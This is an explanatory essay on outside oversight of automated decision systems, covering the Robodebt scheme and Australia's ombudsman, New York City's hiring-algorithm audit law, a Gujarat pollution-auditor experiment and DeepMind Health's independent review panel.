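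Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$500 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. She owes nothing, but if the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified rule), the system claims back A$250 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$3,250. A 10% recovery fee could raise this to A$3,575.

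This error occurs when the tax record shows a job lasting all year. It happened to Ms H, a complainant described by the acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. She told the ombudsman's office that she had left her job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the full year. She received a debt notice for A$5,874.53, and the department later reduced the debt to zero. Averaging could also work in a person's favour.

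In theory, people could correct the figures. A letter asked them to confirm their income online, and the system averaged it if they didn't reply or left gaps. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his annual total because it was correct, and received a debt of A$3,777.43 as a result. Ms B's letters went to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. Under the old process, the department could use its legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under the new process, people had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from as far back as 2010, although the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years.

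In five cases that Glenn lists together, reassessment cut the debts from a total of A$16,211 to A$1,210. The office picked these cases from complaints, so they don't show how common such errors were. The department did not know how common they were, because it had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low.

Automation greatly increased the number of people at risk. The department had been finding about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigating the 20,000 that looked most serious. With automation, it expected to pursue 783,000 in 2016–17. The Royal Commission called the decision to remove human intervention "a key factor in the harm it did", according to Information Age.

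The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Official counts of the victims are higher. A minister put the number at 433,000, as reported by The New Daily (2023), and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives "more than 500,000". These counts may include people who received a false debt but never paid it. The government eventually cancelled the debts based on averaging, repaid the money and reached a settlement with victims that The Canberra Times puts at A$1.2 billion. Critics also say the debt notices contributed to several suicides.

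### A watchdog that cannot give orders

The ombudsman can investigate a complaint or open an "own motion" investigation without one. The office can demand documents from an agency, and withholding them is an offence. It can publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order an agency to cancel a debt or switch off a system. The Governor-General appoints the ombudsman on the government's advice, whereas Sweden's parliament chooses its own ombudsmen. The office is meant to be impartial, so it can act as a proxy for complainants only by checking whether an agency has treated them fairly and lawfully.

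For people on benefits, complaining to the ombudsman was still more realistic than going to court. Louise Macleod, a senior official in the ombudsman's office, told the Royal Commission that many of them lacked the means to take a case to a tribunal or the Federal Court. A few did, and in March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. The department accepted the decision without appealing, which helped that person but left the system unchanged.

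The ombudsman could learn from complaints what those separate cases had in common. From November 2016 to January 2017 the ombudsman's office received only 241 complaints about Robodebt debts, although 126,571 people had been sent such debts in 2016. The office still noticed the increase. In January it received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink, 87% more than in the previous July. It opened its own investigation on 10 January 2017, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

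### The legal advice from 2014

The central question was whether the law allowed the government to base a debt on averaged income. The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. Social Services lawyers had advised in December 2014 that the legislation did not support averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) uses emails and testimony to reconstruct what the two departments then told the ombudsman.

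Staff from the ombudsman's office met Social Services on 16 January. A Human Services official who attended wrote afterwards that the ombudsman's staff were comfortable with the policy and would focus on how Human Services had carried it out. Social Services then asked its lawyers whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort", when no other information was available. On 24 January a lawyer replied in a short email that it was, but warned that she had no details of the data or the period involved. The Royal Commission later found that this advice was incorrect and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

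On 30 January the ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report and invited comments. Agencies need a chance to correct factual errors, but one official saw a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He expected the ombudsman's staff, who were short of time, to copy and paste the department's wording. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness, and objected to the word "improve" because it suggested that something was wrong. The department did not get everything it wanted, as the ombudsman still recommended many improvements in the published report.

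On 19 February the office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. One official first argued that the request did not cover the 2014 advice, but the department's lawyers disagreed, and he drafted a reply that included it. Four days later the department sent only the favourable 2017 advice. The anti-corruption commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had probably removed the 2014 advice.

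The omission lasted less than a week. Human Services had already given the office a 2015 briefing for ministers, which mentioned advice that the plan would need new legislation. Macleod noticed the reference and asked for the advice. Social Services sent it on 1 March and said Human Services had since changed the plan to meet the department's concerns. That was false because Robodebt still automatically averaged the income of people who did not respond, as in the plan the lawyers had rejected.

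### What the published report left out

A draft appendix dated 10 March explained how averaging worked, identified its flaws and concluded that the law did not authorise it. The office removed this passage before publishing the report on 10 April. The anti-corruption commission found no explanation for the removal.

Glenn's report instead said that, given the information the department had at the time, "the debts raised by the OCI [the system's official abbreviation] are accurate". By this standard, the false A$3,250 debt in the example above would be accurate, because the department had only an annual total and did the arithmetic correctly. The report said elsewhere that averaging could overstate a debt, but a reader of the main finding could easily miss this.

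The report also rejected claims that Robodebt had a 20% error rate. About a fifth of the people who received a first letter owed nothing once they had explained the discrepancy, about the same share as under the manual process. Glenn reasonably pointed out that the letter was only a request for an explanation. But the figure left out people who never replied, whose debts were the most likely to rest on averaging. The same share also meant far more people in a much larger programme, since a fifth of 783,000 is about 157,000, compared with 4,000 for a fifth of 20,000.

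After the office raised concerns, the department stopped adding the recovery fee automatically, explained more clearly how to avoid it, and began sending first letters by registered post. The report made eight recommendations, all of which the department accepted, and urged it to evaluate the system before expanding it. But these changes mainly helped complainants cope with the averaging, though several had objected to the averaging itself. Similarly, Amsterdam's developers had responded to advice to stop by improving their algorithm.

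In the report, the ombudsman thanked the department for its cooperation. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt" but left out Glenn's condition that people had to enter their income correctly. In the Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017), Senator Rachel Siewert called the report "carefully worded" and objected that averaging would continue.

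### Deception, and a failure to press

Glenn told the Royal Commission that he chose not to comment on legality because he could not reach a clear answer. He said his staff were concerned, but "we couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". There is a case for this caution, because an ombudsman is not a court, and one who wrongly declares a large government programme unlawful will find it harder to persuade agencies the next time.

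The ombudsman had options between declaring Robodebt unlawful and saying nothing. He could have asked outside lawyers for advice, formally recommended that the department do so, or published the draft passage on legality. The Royal Commission found at least seven reasons for doubt, including that his own staff were unconvinced by Social Services' advice. It concluded that the unresolved question of legality should not have stopped him from publishing the draft passage.

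The ombudsman's office puts more of the blame on the departments. In 2023 it said that Human Services had withheld documents, which made it harder for the office to judge whether Robodebt was lawful. At the hearings, Macleod was shown emails she had never seen, and she said the department had not taken part in good faith. A lawsuit similarly accused Oakland's police of withholding documents from the city's privacy commission, but in Australia the anti-corruption commission also found deliberate deception.

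The deception probably mattered, because Glenn would have found it much harder to treat the legal question as evenly balanced after an honest reply on 1 March. Such a reply would have disclosed that Social Services dropped its objection after Human Services promised not to use averaging, and that Human Services then broke the promise. However, the office's own staff drafted the appendix after the false reply and still rejected the department's legal argument, concluding that averaging was unauthorised. The deception therefore cannot fully explain why the public never read their conclusion.

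The Royal Commission found that the report's silence gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy". Ministers and others who wanted the scheme to continue could answer advocacy groups, journalists and political opponents by citing an independent watchdog that had examined the system and called its debts accurate. Even the anti-corruption commission wrote in its 2026 account that the ombudsman "determined" that Robodebt complied with legislation, a judgement Glenn says he chose not to make.

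Nobody can know whether Robodebt would have ended sooner without the report. The government was committed to it and had already ignored much criticism. But the office had another chance to raise the issue when it followed up on its recommendations. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on all eight, while the department was still averaging people's income. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised that parts of the method did not comply with the law. The government stopped basing debts solely on averaging in November, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

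### A finding of corruption without a prosecution

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson had intentionally misled or tried to mislead the ombudsman by leaving out the 2014 advice and approving the false explanation. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services in 2015 by telling its officials that the plan would not involve averaging. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the plan began.

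Its findings against Wilson were narrower than the Royal Commission's. It did not think she had misled the ombudsman at the January meeting, which was only about the scope of the investigation. It also cleared a colleague who had worked on the false explanation, because she had pieced it together from incomplete records and may have believed it. It reasoned that Wilson knew the explanation was false because she had personally accepted Human Services' promise not to use averaging. She also had a motive, since she risked severe criticism if anyone found out how little she had done to check.

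The commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Wilson had conceded to the commission that she had probably removed the 2014 advice, but Australian law bars prosecutors from using the evidence she gave there against her. The commission thought that without this evidence, a jury could not rule out that someone else had removed the advice or that she had believed the explanation. The commission's private hearings established much of what happened but produced little that a criminal court could use. Both officials had retired by then.

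### New duties towards the ombudsman

Parliament strengthened the ombudsman's office with a law that took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. Agency heads and their staff must now use their "best endeavours" to help the ombudsman, according to Fellows in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25*. The law also widens the office's access to agency records and makes it an offence not to provide reasonable facilities for that access, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal government strengthens accountability measures after Robodebt inquiry*. In the parliamentary debate, the opposition politician Paul Fletcher (2024) said the bill would let the ombudsman enter agencies' premises to obtain information. He also said that, as he understood it, agency heads already generally helped with investigations, though Wilson's conduct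 suggests that this was not always true.

The duty to help is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to lie, since knowingly giving the ombudsman false information could already be a crime. It may have more effect on officials who read requests as narrowly as they can, as one did with the request for legal advice. Direct access to records should help more, because the ombudsman's office no longer has to rely on an agency to decide what to send.

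The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that each agency's legal division oversee its replies to the ombudsman. This addresses a failure in 2017, when Social Services' lawyers said both pieces of advice should go to the ombudsman but someone more senior left one out. It would not have prevented the weak 2017 advice, which came from the same legal division. The commission further recommended that the ombudsman keep a log of communications with the agency under investigation, which could make it easier to see who had asked for a passage to be changed.

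There is still little evidence that the reforms work. The anti-corruption commission considers them sufficient to prevent a repeat of Wilson's conduct, but it relies on advice from the prime minister's department in February 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations. That advice does not show whether agencies follow the new rules. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the ombudsman's office used its new access to find a document that an agency had failed to send.

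The reforms also do much less to address the office's own failure. They do not oblige an ombudsman who doubts that a system is lawful to seek outside advice or to publish those doubts. Iain Anderson, the ombudsman in 2023, promised to use the office's full powers where necessary, but a successor could be more cautious. When a review leaves open whether a system is lawful, the office should be required to say so in the summary, next to any finding that the system is accurate.

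Even a bolder ombudsman would have intervened only after people had received false debts. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the government consult national welfare advocacy groups before changing the social security system, and consider setting up a reference group to report on benefit recipients' experiences. Neither proposal would give recipients a veto, but almost any casual worker could have told the department in 2015 that a year's pay is not spread evenly across 26 fortnights.

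## New York City's hiring-algorithm auditors

New York City requires an independent audit before an employer uses certain software to screen job applicants, whereas Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt only after complaints. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, the auditor must test the software every year for differences in outcomes by sex and race. Rejected applicants cannot see other applicants' results, so an auditor with all the results could find a pattern that no single complaint would reveal. But the employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

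### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or make recommendations about people, if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion. The law doesn't define that phrase, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined it narrowly in its rule. Under the rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. As an example of overruling, DCWP described a company whose staff pick ten applicants to interview before software removes those who are not a "good fit".

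New York City's law does not apply to an employer that bases 40% of its hiring decision on a software score, 40% on an interview and 20% on a work test, because the score does not outweigh the interview. It would apply if the score counted for 45% and the interview for 35%. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can rarely see the weights. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, and some employers say theirs fall outside the final definition.

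DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law also does not cover software that searches a database of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The law applies only to jobs linked to an office in the city, although fully remote jobs can qualify.

A covered employer may use the tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. Applicants may ask for a different selection process or an accommodation, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to agree. DLA Piper's *Critical audit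 of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates this provision by calling it a right to "opt out". Other laws, such as those on disability, may require the employer to agree.

Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so an employer that ran an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000. Each failure to notify an applicant is also a violation, so a company with thousands of applicants could owe far more.

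### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. US federal agencies use a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio is exactly at this threshold, and would have been 0.793 if the tool had selected one fewer woman.

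Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a hiring tool must meet. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the published ratio.

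A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because more people in one group may have a qualification that the job really requires. A tool with high ratios may still discriminate, because the law requires auditors to test for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. For example, a tool could reject nearly every applicant over 60 and still have perfect published ratios.

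The ratios are also unreliable for small groups. In an example in the city's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in this example would remove all Native American applicants. Leaving them out avoids reporting a nearly meaningless number, but the smallest groups may then never learn anything from the audit.

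Some tools only give scores and leave the employer to set the cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.25, so an auditor can follow the rule exactly and still miss a disparity in who gets interviewed.

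### Who counts as independent

Under the city's rule, an auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. Anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool is disqualified. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either.

The first draft of the rule would have let companies use their own employees as auditors if those employees had not worked on the tool. DCWP removed this option in the second draft. A witness at a January 2023 hearing asked the department to restore it (DCWP, 2023), but the final rule kept the ban. The ban matters because an employee can rarely be fully independent of the employer, as the data protection officer's position shows.

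The ban on financial interests evidently does not cover the audit fee, since companies commission and pay for these audits. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, and can therefore choose the auditor even though its sales depend on a good result. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several companies if the employer contributed data or is using the tool for the first time.

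The auditor also depends on the company for information. The law gives auditors no right to see the system or its data, and some told researchers they had serious trouble getting what they needed. The employer publishes the summary and can hire a different auditor the following year. It could also commission a second audit straight away, using a different period or data source, because the law requires it to publish only the most recent one. There is no evidence of how often this happens, but an outsider would be unlikely to notice.

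### What employers published

Employers do not have to send their audits to the city, and the city keeps no public collection of them, so researchers had to search company websites. An early search by Lucas Wright and colleagues covered 391 employers and found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They called the result "null compliance". When an employer's website has no audit, a reader cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, does not use such software, or has decided that its software is not covered.

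In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues describe a larger search that took hundreds of hours. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each result for one tool and position as an audit. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue had published one. An industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, but the law may not cover much of that software, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies break the law.

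Three of the eleven auditors produced 56% of the reports: Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each, and BABL AI with 16%. This concentration is not necessarily bad, since a firm that has done many audits should be better at them. But in such a small market, a large vendor with many customers can be worth a great deal to an auditor.

The reports often left out basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the job the tool was used for in 62% of the audits, or the date it was first used in 86%. The law requires employers to publish that date. The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier results.

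Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the rule permits when there are too few real records. The city set no standards for test data, and some of the results show almost nothing about how the tools treat people. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

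The most serious gap was in data on applicants' race and sex. Some applicants' data was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several audits it was missing for most applicants. Applicants may prefer not to provide it, and the rule forbids auditors from estimating it.

Gerchick and colleagues examined how much this could matter by calculating the highest and lowest ratio each group could have if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it. In the earlier example, the tool selected 120 of 300 women. If another 100 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 120/400, or 0.30, and their ratio 0.60. If it selected all 100, the rate would be 220/400, or 0.55, and the ratio 1.10. The published ratio of 0.80 is therefore consistent with either a large disadvantage or a small advantage for women.

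Among the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share that could have been below 0.80 fell to 28%. Both figures show what is possible given the available data and don't measure the tools' actual results.

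Of the audits that employers published, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80, always for race or a combination of race and sex. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.80, but an audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.80 to count toward the 53%. Auditors also calculated the ratios inconsistently. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one selected at the highest rate.

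These findings count against the idea that auditors simply conceal bad results for their clients. There may still be a subtler effect, because clients with the worst results had the most reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts, including in audits where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no case of it failing a tool. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the figures.

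### How the city checked the audits

DCWP had not asked for this task. In June 2025 its commissioner told city councillors that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective" in a report published on 2 December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). When the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain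 to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because DCWP asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer never sent the required notice probably doesn't know that one was used. The people with the strongest grounds for complaint are therefore the least able to complain. This makes two complaints in two years weak evidence of how many employers obeyed the law.

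The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the data and methods, publication, and the independence of auditors. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's findings were not formal rulings against employers, but a few borderline cases cannot explain a difference of 17 to 1. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

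DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints, review audits more closely and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to look for violations before receiving complaints, to study why there were so few, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, one of the three leading auditors, which gains business when employers fear enforcement. However, their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

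### City action in 2026

Sam Levine became DCWP commissioner in January 2026. The following month, the department announced inspections of employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them (DCWP, 2026). The campaign targeted agencies that exploit job seekers, but it shows that the department can look for violations on its own initiative.

By August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's public page on Local Law 144, listed the three failures people can report: no audit, no published summary and no notice. It also linked to an online complaint form, which should help people who can't get through by phone.

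New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders the city's technology department to study how algorithms affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees. The study must cover any feedback received from employees, but the law does not require anyone to ask for it and does not mention rejected applicants. It leaves Local Law 144 unchanged. A bill introduced in May would create an office to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

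Enforcement may become stricter even without new legislation. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department now has more money, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. These measures do not change who chooses and pays the auditor.

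### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on that question comes from an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports the results. The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. As in New York, companies chose and paid their own auditors.

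The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when repeat measurements showed 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

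The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. Those plants faced the greatest risk of penalties once the regulator had accurate figures.

The experiment is strong evidence for the changes as a whole but weaker evidence for any single one, because the researchers made them together. It cannot show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. An auditor paid from a central fund might still have copied last year's figures if nobody had repeated the measurements.

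### What would carry over to hiring software

New York's auditors have much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors. An auditor who displeases a client can lose next year's contract, and a vendor may prefer an auditor known for choosing data that favors the vendor's tool. The city could charge a fee for each tool, assign auditors at random and recheck a sample of the audits. Rechecking should be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution could change between visits, because a second auditor can repeat the calculation on the same data.

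Another weakness is that, while pollution auditors take samples from the chimney, hiring auditors usually work from records that the employer or vendor collected and selected. Randomly assigning auditors would not fill gaps in those records, such as applicants' missing race and sex. Gujarat's reform helped partly because auditors had been lying about pollution levels they could measure. In New York, much of the problem comes from choices that the rules permit and an honest auditor could make, such as using the median as a cut-off or pooling data from many employers.

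The other big difference is that Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could act against plants that exceeded them. Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, so more truthful audits might not lead any employer to change its software, except perhaps to avoid a discrimination lawsuit. If random assignment made audits tougher but employers could still decide for themselves whether the law covered them, more of them might decide that it did not.

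The city should therefore begin with a public register of hiring tools, including those that employers consider exempt and the reasons for the exemption. Independent payment of auditors, rechecks, and a required written explanation for any low ratio would be more useful after that. A similar conflict of interest arises when developers of the most capable AI models pay outside evaluators, although what those evaluators measure is much less settled than selection rates.

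### No seat for applicants

Applicants have no part in choosing or instructing the auditor and no right to question the auditor afterwards, so even an auditor under no financial pressure would not represent them. Applicants can read the summary, ask the employer what data the tool collects and complain to the city. Civil rights groups commented on the draft rules and attended a discussion with DCWP in 2023, but the law gives them no role in individual audits.

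In Germany, employers pay for works councils' AI experts, but the experts work on the councils' questions, which shows that the party paying for a review need not control it. Job applicants are harder to organise because they apply once and then disperse, and most don't want to annoy a company they hope to work for. A disability organisation or legal aid group could represent them, with the right to add questions to the audit and see the full report.

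Such a group would probably start with what the current audit leaves out. It might ask how the tool scores someone with a five-year gap in employment, or whether a video assessment works for an applicant with a stammer. It could also ask for the ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses. The auditor could often calculate that in an afternoon from data already on file, but only the company paying for the audit can currently ask for it.

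## Review panels appointed by DeepMind Health and Axon

Some technology companies have appointed outside reviewers voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its well-being council, whereas New York employers hire auditors because a city law requires it. There is enough evidence to judge what two earlier voluntary panels achieved. DeepMind Health, which made software for British hospitals, gave its reviewers unusual freedom to investigate and publish, but the panel ended when the business moved to Google. Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, followed its ethics board's advice on face recognition in 2019. Three years later it announced a plan for armed drones without consulting the board, and most members resigned.

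### Nine reviewers and no secrecy clause

DeepMind is a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, sent DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to sudden kidney damage. Streams used a standard health service formula, not AI, though DeepMind expected to add AI later. Many people disliked the idea of a Google company holding medical records, and *New Scientist* criticised the arrangement in April 2016.

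DeepMind had announced the review panel that February, when it founded its health unit. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, personally chose nine people with relevant expertise and a reputation for integrity. They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. In the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), Suleyman wrote that the company needed angry and critical people "to yell at us".

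The reviewers signed a short pledge instead of a confidentiality agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They chose their own subjects, read the company's contracts without redactions, and hired staff and experts without asking for approval. The company gave them £50,000 a year, and agreed to pay more when they spent £59,315. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report, and the company had no say in what they wrote, according to Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*

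Data protection officers and works councils have duties of secrecy, so the reviewers were freer than either to disclose what they learned. But the reviewers could only advise, and the company had chosen all of them, by a method they called "ad hoc".

### Security, law and patients

The reviewers could not judge the software's security themselves, so they asked three specialist firms for quotes and hired First Base Technologies. Over two weeks, its analysts examined the app, its connections to other systems, the server and the data centre. They found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the reviewers published the full results. When Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider such an audit, it replied that it already knew its software was secure.

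A year later the reviewers wrote that DeepMind had dealt with the weaknesses, which was more than the company itself claimed. Its reply, printed on the same page, described several of the fixes as still planned, including one that depended on changes to other people's software. The remaining risks seem to have been small.

They also commissioned a legal opinion on the Royal Free's records from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. He concluded that DeepMind had processed the data only on the hospital's behalf and had not broken its agreement, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it handed over the records.

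The opinion held up well, but it addressed the company's question better than the one patients would mainly want answered, which is whether anyone should have transferred the records at all. The reviewers said they had no role in reviewing the hospital and would not comment further on its obligations. They could investigate anything DeepMind did, but a hospital deployment has at least two decision-makers, and the panel could not question the hospital.

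The reviewers had more visible influence on patient involvement. In 2017 they criticised the company for doing too little to engage the wider public, especially about its link to Google. By June 2018 the company had an online group of more than 50 patients and carers and had held workshops and a day-long meeting to agree on its values. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) called this the most radical transformation in the company's work since the first report. The panel had also commissioned a review from Simon Denegri, a national director for patient involvement in research. He found that members of the group did not always know their role, that the group was not diverse enough, and that paying members in shop vouchers put the poorest at a disadvantage. The reviewers suggested giving patients a voice in the leadership team and perhaps, in time, a formal advisory board.

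King (2018) replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, promising to address diversity and accessibility but not mentioning a place for patients in the leadership.

The clearest evidence of the reviewers' influence is in small features of Streams. An ergonomics firm working for them recommended a warning for when a phone lost its signal, and further work on a button labelled "Will you see this person". DeepMind added the warning and replaced the button's yes-or-no answer, which experts considered ambiguous, with three options. But DeepMind and the Royal Free had already replaced their unclear data agreement in November 2016, months before the reviewers' first report. Critical press coverage in spring 2016 probably contributed more to that change.

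### The owner's decision

The panel's terms changed in 2018. The reviewers had worked unpaid as a sign of independence, but this favoured people whose employers would donate their time, so they proposed a payment of £6,157 a year. They had considered asking a foundation to pay instead, but thought people might wonder why a third party would want to save DeepMind money. The company asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside the annual report, and it took the final decision on new reviewers. Each change was defensible, but together they gave the company somewhat more control. One of the three new reviewers, Jeremy Taylor, came from National Voices, a coalition of health charities, which gave him closer ties to patients' organisations than most.

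The same report raised a larger problem. Alphabet, DeepMind Health's parent company, might overrule its promises to do more than the law required, or a new chief executive might change course. "Could this all be ended?" the reviewers asked. They recommended that the company look for ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. King replied by pointing to the binding contracts with hospitals. Those contracts limited what DeepMind could do with patient data, but they did not protect voluntary promises, including the promise to have a panel.

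Within months, a reorganisation ended DeepMind Health. Its research returned to the main DeepMind company and its apps went to Google Health. Huppert writes that neither has used an equivalent approach. The review ended because the unit no longer existed, without anyone having to dismiss the reviewers or reject their advice.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2019 that there had also been disagreements over the reviewers' access to information, the extent of their power and DeepMind's relationship with Google. Huppert attributes the panel's end to the reorganisation, but he confirms that access was a problem. Because the reviewers had signed no confidentiality agreements, the company could not tell them about matters at the level of Alphabet, presumably including plans to break up the unit.

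Huppert calls the result "a mixed bag". He thinks the reviewers improved how the company operated but failed to show the public that it was trustworthy. They had too little time and too low a profile, and journalists used to sanitised reports sometimes read published criticisms as hints of something worse. He also asks why people should have trusted the reviewers as proxies. Their integrity and expertise were good reasons to believe what they reported, but weaker reasons to accept their judgement on what patients wanted, since patients had not chosen them and could not replace them. The reviewers did invite suggestions from the public by email.

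### Axon's promise on face recognition

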